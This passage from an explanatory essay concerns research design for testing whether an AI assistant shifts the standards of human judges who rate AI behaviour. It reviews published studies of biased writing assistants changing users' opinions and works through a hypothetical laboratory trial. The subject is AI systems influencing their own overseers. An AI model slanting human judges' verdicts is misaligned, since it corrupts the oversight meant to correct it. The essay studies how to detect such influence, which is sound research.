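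The difference of 4 points is twice what a comparison with unassisted judges would give, so the laboratory needs only a quarter as many judges per group, about 98 instead of 390. Dropout could still distort the result, because judges may leave if their assistant is much stricter or more lenient than they are. If those who leave are the judges who resist their assistant, the remaining judges will diverge more than the full groups would have.

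*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment of this kind, in which 1,506 Americans were asked to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had a GPT-3-based writing assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Half of them got suggestions presenting social media as good for society, and the other half got suggestions presenting it as bad.

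People with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue the assistant's side in their posts. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The two assistants moved survey answers in opposite directions, by 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations. If people had only been reacting to the novelty of an assistant, both groups' answers should have moved in the same direction.

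Only about 14% of participants guessed that the study might concern the assistant's effect on opinions, so a wish to please the researchers probably doesn't explain the result. But participants answered the survey in the same session as the writing task, and some may have wanted to be consistent with what they had just written. The researchers also didn't measure opinions before the task. They asked people at the end what they had believed beforehand, and the assistant had slightly affected those answers.

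Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues addressed some of these weaknesses in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (2026). In the first of its two experiments, described by Dolan in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026), 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education. Some wrote alone, some received AI suggestions in favour of testing, and some read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. The suggestions shifted opinions more than the list did, and by nearly half a point on a five-point scale compared with writing alone. An assistant that drafts a judge's written reasons might therefore influence the judge more than one that only lists considerations.

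Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of people who accepted no suggestions, so seeing a suggestion may be enough to influence someone. But these people were not a random subset, and they may have held different opinions from the start.

The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People who received suggestions moved towards the AI's position, while the control group did not move. The assistant leaned only one way on each topic, conservative on some and liberal on others, so a general shift to the left or right can't explain the results. Testing both leans on the same topic would have given more direct evidence. The researchers did not test whether the changes lasted.

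A neutral assistant is also worth including. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 299 Democrats and Republicans to a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot. In one task, participants divided a city's spare money among four services, discussed their plan with the chatbot and could then revise it. Democrats with the conservative chatbot cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points, while Republicans with the liberal chatbot raised it by an average of 5.0.

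In another task, people learned about obscure political topics. On topics that liberals usually support, the neutral chatbot moved both parties' supporters in a liberal direction, and the liberal chatbot had no detectable further effect. The conservative chatbot's users, however, ended up significantly less supportive than the neutral chatbot's users. Without the conservative chatbot, researchers might have concluded that chatbots don't influence such opinions. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* reports a similar design with AI advice that reinforced gender stereotypes, challenged them or did neither. Depending on its direction, the advice amplified or reversed people's own bias.

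These experiments show that an assistant's lean can change people's opinions, but not how much of a laboratory's past drift came from its own assistant, which may lean less strongly or less consistently.

### Why a laboratory should not secretly slant its assistant

A laboratory should not secretly use a deliberately slanted assistant to influence working judges, because their verdicts could carry the slant into a real AI system. The judges also have not agreed to let their employer experiment on their moral standards, and they may find it hard to refuse if asked.

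Judges are unlikely to notice an AI's slant themselves. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that roughly three-quarters of the people who received biased suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced". In Teng and colleagues' Hong Kong study of moral ratings, participants rated the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one.

Telling judges afterwards may not undo the change either. Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately after, and neither reduced the shift. In Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*, Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said that "nothing helped". Fisher and colleagues explained the bias at the end and let participants withdraw their data from the study. Nobody did, and withdrawing would not have restored their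 earlier opinions.

Warnings seem to help in some conversations. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a general warning given before people talked to a persuasive AI. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), messages about a chatbot's political bias made it less able to talk people out of misconceptions. People may find it easier to resist an argument in a conversation than a suggestion in their own half-written sentence. Disclosure may shrink the effect the experiment is meant to measure, because it can put judges on guard.

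A more acceptable trial would recruit volunteers who don't work as overseers, and tell them that their assistant may lean towards leniency or strictness. Their verdicts should never be used to train or approve a real system, and the researchers should check weeks later whether the influence remains. With working judges, the laboratory can openly compare two assistants that it would be willing to use anyway. Suppose one is more lenient about deletions and the other about flattery. If the assistants influence the judges, each group should move towards its own assistant's verdicts on both kinds of case. Neither group needs an assistant that is lenient or strict about everything.

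### Outcomes that AI should not affect

A negative-control outcome is one that the suspected bias would change but the treatment shouldn't. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026) explain in *Negative controls and how to use them* that both conditions matter. If the assistant changes the outcome, a real influence will look like bias, and if the bias doesn't affect the outcome, the test can't detect that bias.

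Scores from before the trial meet the first condition because later AI use can't affect them. *Negative Control Falsification Tests for Instrumental Variable Designs* (Danieli, Nevo and colleagues, 2023) describes a study that used Fox News's position on local cable systems as an instrument for how much people watched the channel. Cable companies might have given it better positions in places that were already conservative, so the researchers checked whether position was related to the Republican vote in 1996. Comparing the baseline scores of the judges who remain in each group tests for bias from dropout in the same way.

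The vignettes about late refunds are another negative control. Judges know whether they have an assistant, which may affect how they answer. Núñez and Matthews (2025), in *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes*, recommend a negative control outcome that people report or measure under the same influences as the main outcome. Judges score the refund cases in the same session and on the same scale as the anchor cases, so a change in how they use the scale should affect both.

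The refund test could miss a real AI effect or suggest one that isn't there. An assistant that made judges more forgiving about everything would raise their refund scores too, and the laboratory might mistake its influence for a change in scale use. An invitation that made judges think their employer wanted leniency towards AI could raise anchor scores without affecting refund scores. To check for this reaction, the laboratory can ask judges how lenient they think it wants them to be about AI. It should ask after sending the invitation but before switching the assistant on, so that AI use can't affect the answers.

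Even a suitable control can miss a bias when the estimate is imprecise. Suppose that in the encouragement trial, with 600 judges per group, refund scores rise by 0.2 points more among invited judges, with a standard error of 0.58. The 95% interval runs from −0.9 to 1.3, so a bias of 1 point remains possible, and it would account for most of the 1.6-point difference in drift. Bots and colleagues advise researchers to decide beforehand what would count as no effect. *Negative controls* adds that two opposing biases can cancel and make the result falsely reassuring.

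### When different designs agree

A laboratory can gain confidence by combining designs that have different weaknesses. Epidemiologists call this triangulation, which *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* (Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith, 2017) defines as combining approaches whose main sources of bias are different and largely unrelated. Agreement between the results is most convincing when the likely biases point in opposite directions, because biases alone would then make the results disagree.

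If judges react to the invitation itself, an encouragement trial would probably overestimate AI's effect on their values. Spillovers and secret AI use at home would usually make a dose trial underestimate it. If both trials show about 4 points of drift, neither kind of bias is a good explanation. Several regressions on one trial's data would be much weaker evidence of AI influence, since they could all share that trial's flaws.

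The designs must also estimate the same effect. Lawlor and colleagues compare three estimates of how lower blood pressure affects heart disease. The benefit was smallest in drug trials, larger in studies that followed people over time, and largest in studies of genetic variants that affect blood pressure from birth. Bias didn't seem to explain this order, because the likely biases would have exaggerated the benefit in the drug trials and the follow-up studies. A better explanation was how long people had lower blood pressure, which was about 5 years in the drug trials, 13 in the follow-up studies and 55 in the genetic studies. Similarly, a trial of a two-week break from AI and a trial of different doses over a year can give different results even if both are sound.

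*Triangulation in biomedical research* warns that different methods can agree because they share a flaw in the data. All the laboratory's designs rely on the anchor cases. If judges who are used to an assistant secretly consult it during the measurement, every design may find the same false drift. *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* recommends choosing complementary approaches in advance, which can include different measures. The laboratory could collect decisions about blocking a release as a second outcome, in a supervised room.

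### An invitation effect without a dose gradient

Suppose the laboratory divides its 1,200 judges between three trials. In the dose trial, 400 judges get help with 0%, 25%, 50% or 100% of their cases. In the invitation trial, a random half of another 400 receive a message from the director inviting them to use the assistant. The last 400 handle confidential cases and can't use AI at work or at home, but a random half of them receive the same message. After a year, the laboratory finds the following differences:

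| Comparison | Difference in drift | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Help with every case rather than none (fitted line) | 0.0 | −2.6 to 2.7 |
| Invited rather than uninvited, with access to AI | 2.8 | 0.8 to 4.8 |
| Invited rather than uninvited, without access to AI | 2.4 | 0.4 to 4.4 |

The invitation raised AI use by 40 percentage points among judges with access. If the invitation affected verdicts only through AI use, the complier effect would be 2.8/0.40 = 7.0 points, with an interval from 2.1 to 11.9. If this trial and the dose trial estimated the same effect, their results would differ this much by chance less than 2% of the time.

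The dose trial may have missed a real influence. If it did, the reason isn't that judges ignored the assistant, because according to the trial's logs they read its assessments about as often as the laboratory intended. The 0% arm drifted by 3.0 points, the same as the uninvited judges in the confidential unit, who work in a separate building and can't use AI. This is evidence against the possibility that AI use at home or spillovers raised drift in the 0% arm to match the other arms.

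The invitation may also have led people to use AI differently. Judges in the dose trial read short assessments, while invited judges could discuss a case with the assistant for an hour, and those who accepted may have been unusually easy to influence. These differences would explain a large effect among judges with access, but not why invited judges without access drifted almost as much.

A reaction to the director's message explains both results, and the test of direction supports this explanation. The assistant is more lenient than the judges about deletions and stricter about flattery. If its opinions had caused the drift, invited judges should have moved in those directions relative to uninvited ones. Instead, their scores rose more on both, by 2.9 points on deletions and 2.7 on flattery. Refund scores hardly changed, which makes a general change in scale use less likely, but a reaction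 specific to AI would also produce this result. Dropout was low and similar in all groups.

The evidence therefore best supports the reading that the message made judges more lenient and that using the assistant added little or nothing. The evidence that the message had an effect is stronger than the evidence that the assistant is harmless. Subtracting the message's effect on judges without access to the assistant from its effect on judges with access leaves 0.4 points, or 1.0 point per complier, with an interval from about −6 to 8. This subtraction also assumes that judges in the confidential unit react to a message as other judges do. The dose trial is more precise, but it doesn't rule out a drift of almost 3 points when judges use the assistant for every case.

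These results don't yet justify capping AI help, but the laboratory should rewrite the invitation and repeat the trial with a placebo message. It should also find out whether the judges' standards changed or they were giving the scores they thought the director wanted. An outside organization could have the judges score the anchor cases again and promise not to show the laboratory their individual answers. If the invited judges' extra leniency disappears, they were probably trying to please their employer.
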